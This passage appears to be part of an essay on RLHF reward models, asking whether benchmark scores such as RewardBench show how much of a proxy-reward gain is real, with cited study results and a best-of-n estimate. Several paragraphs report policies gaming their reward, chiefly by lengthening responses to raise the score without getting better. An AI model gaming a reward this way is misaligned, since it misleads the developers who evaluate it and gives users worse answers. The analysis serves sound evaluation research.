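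The benchmark's preference labels and the final votes both come from Chatbot Arena users. This is useful for a developer who wants to please those users, but any biases the users have will affect both measurements. A simple scorer called NaiveVerbosityModel, which appears just to favor longer responses, agreed with 59.8% of the votes on hard prompts, beating three of the nine real reward models. Yet it did no better than chance at picking correct answers, and optimizing against it would only make responses longer.

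*Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) reports that training against a 7-billion-parameter reward model tended to raise the reward by lengthening responses. It also reports that reward models with higher RewardBench scores didn't reliably lead to better results on ArenaHard, a chatbot benchmark.

A correlation can even reverse depending on which outcome is measured. Kim and colleagues also used nine reward models to pick the best of 16 responses to harmful and harmless requests, and GPT-4o-mini judged whether the chosen response rightly complied or refused. Reward models with higher safety scores on RM-Bench, another popular benchmark, did worse. *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF* (2024) used separate high-accuracy reward models to judge the trained policies and found that reward models of moderate accuracy produced the best policies.

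### What a benchmark score adds to a proxy gain

These studies mostly help developers choose between reward models. A reader can't use their correlations to tell how much of a proxy gain is real, because the correlations don't involve that gain. They would stay the same if every optimized model were ten points worse.

A reward model's very low benchmark score is still a good reason to reject a proxy gain. Training against Malik and colleagues' worst reward model lowered the policy's average from 54.1 to 38.0, and the reward it assigned could have risen throughout. A good benchmark score makes such an extreme failure less likely. But all nine reward models in Frick and colleagues' experiment had good RewardBench scores, and voters judged at least four of the resulting models to be no better.

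For best-of-n, accuracy can give a rough estimate of how much of the gain in score is real if the test pairs are ordinary responses from the same policy to the same kind of prompt. At 60% accuracy, for example, about three tenths of the gain, measured in standard deviations, would be real. The estimate would be too high if the reward model makes worse mistakes among its highest-scoring responses. It could also be too low, because disagreement among the people who labeled the pairs reduces the measured accuracy.

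After reinforcement learning, the policy may write responses unlike any in the benchmark, in which case even this rough conversion no longer works. Researchers could instead sample pairs of responses from the trained policy, ask people which response in each pair is better, and measure the reward model's accuracy on those pairs. But with similar effort, they could ask people to compare the trained policy's responses with the original's, which would measure the improvement directly.
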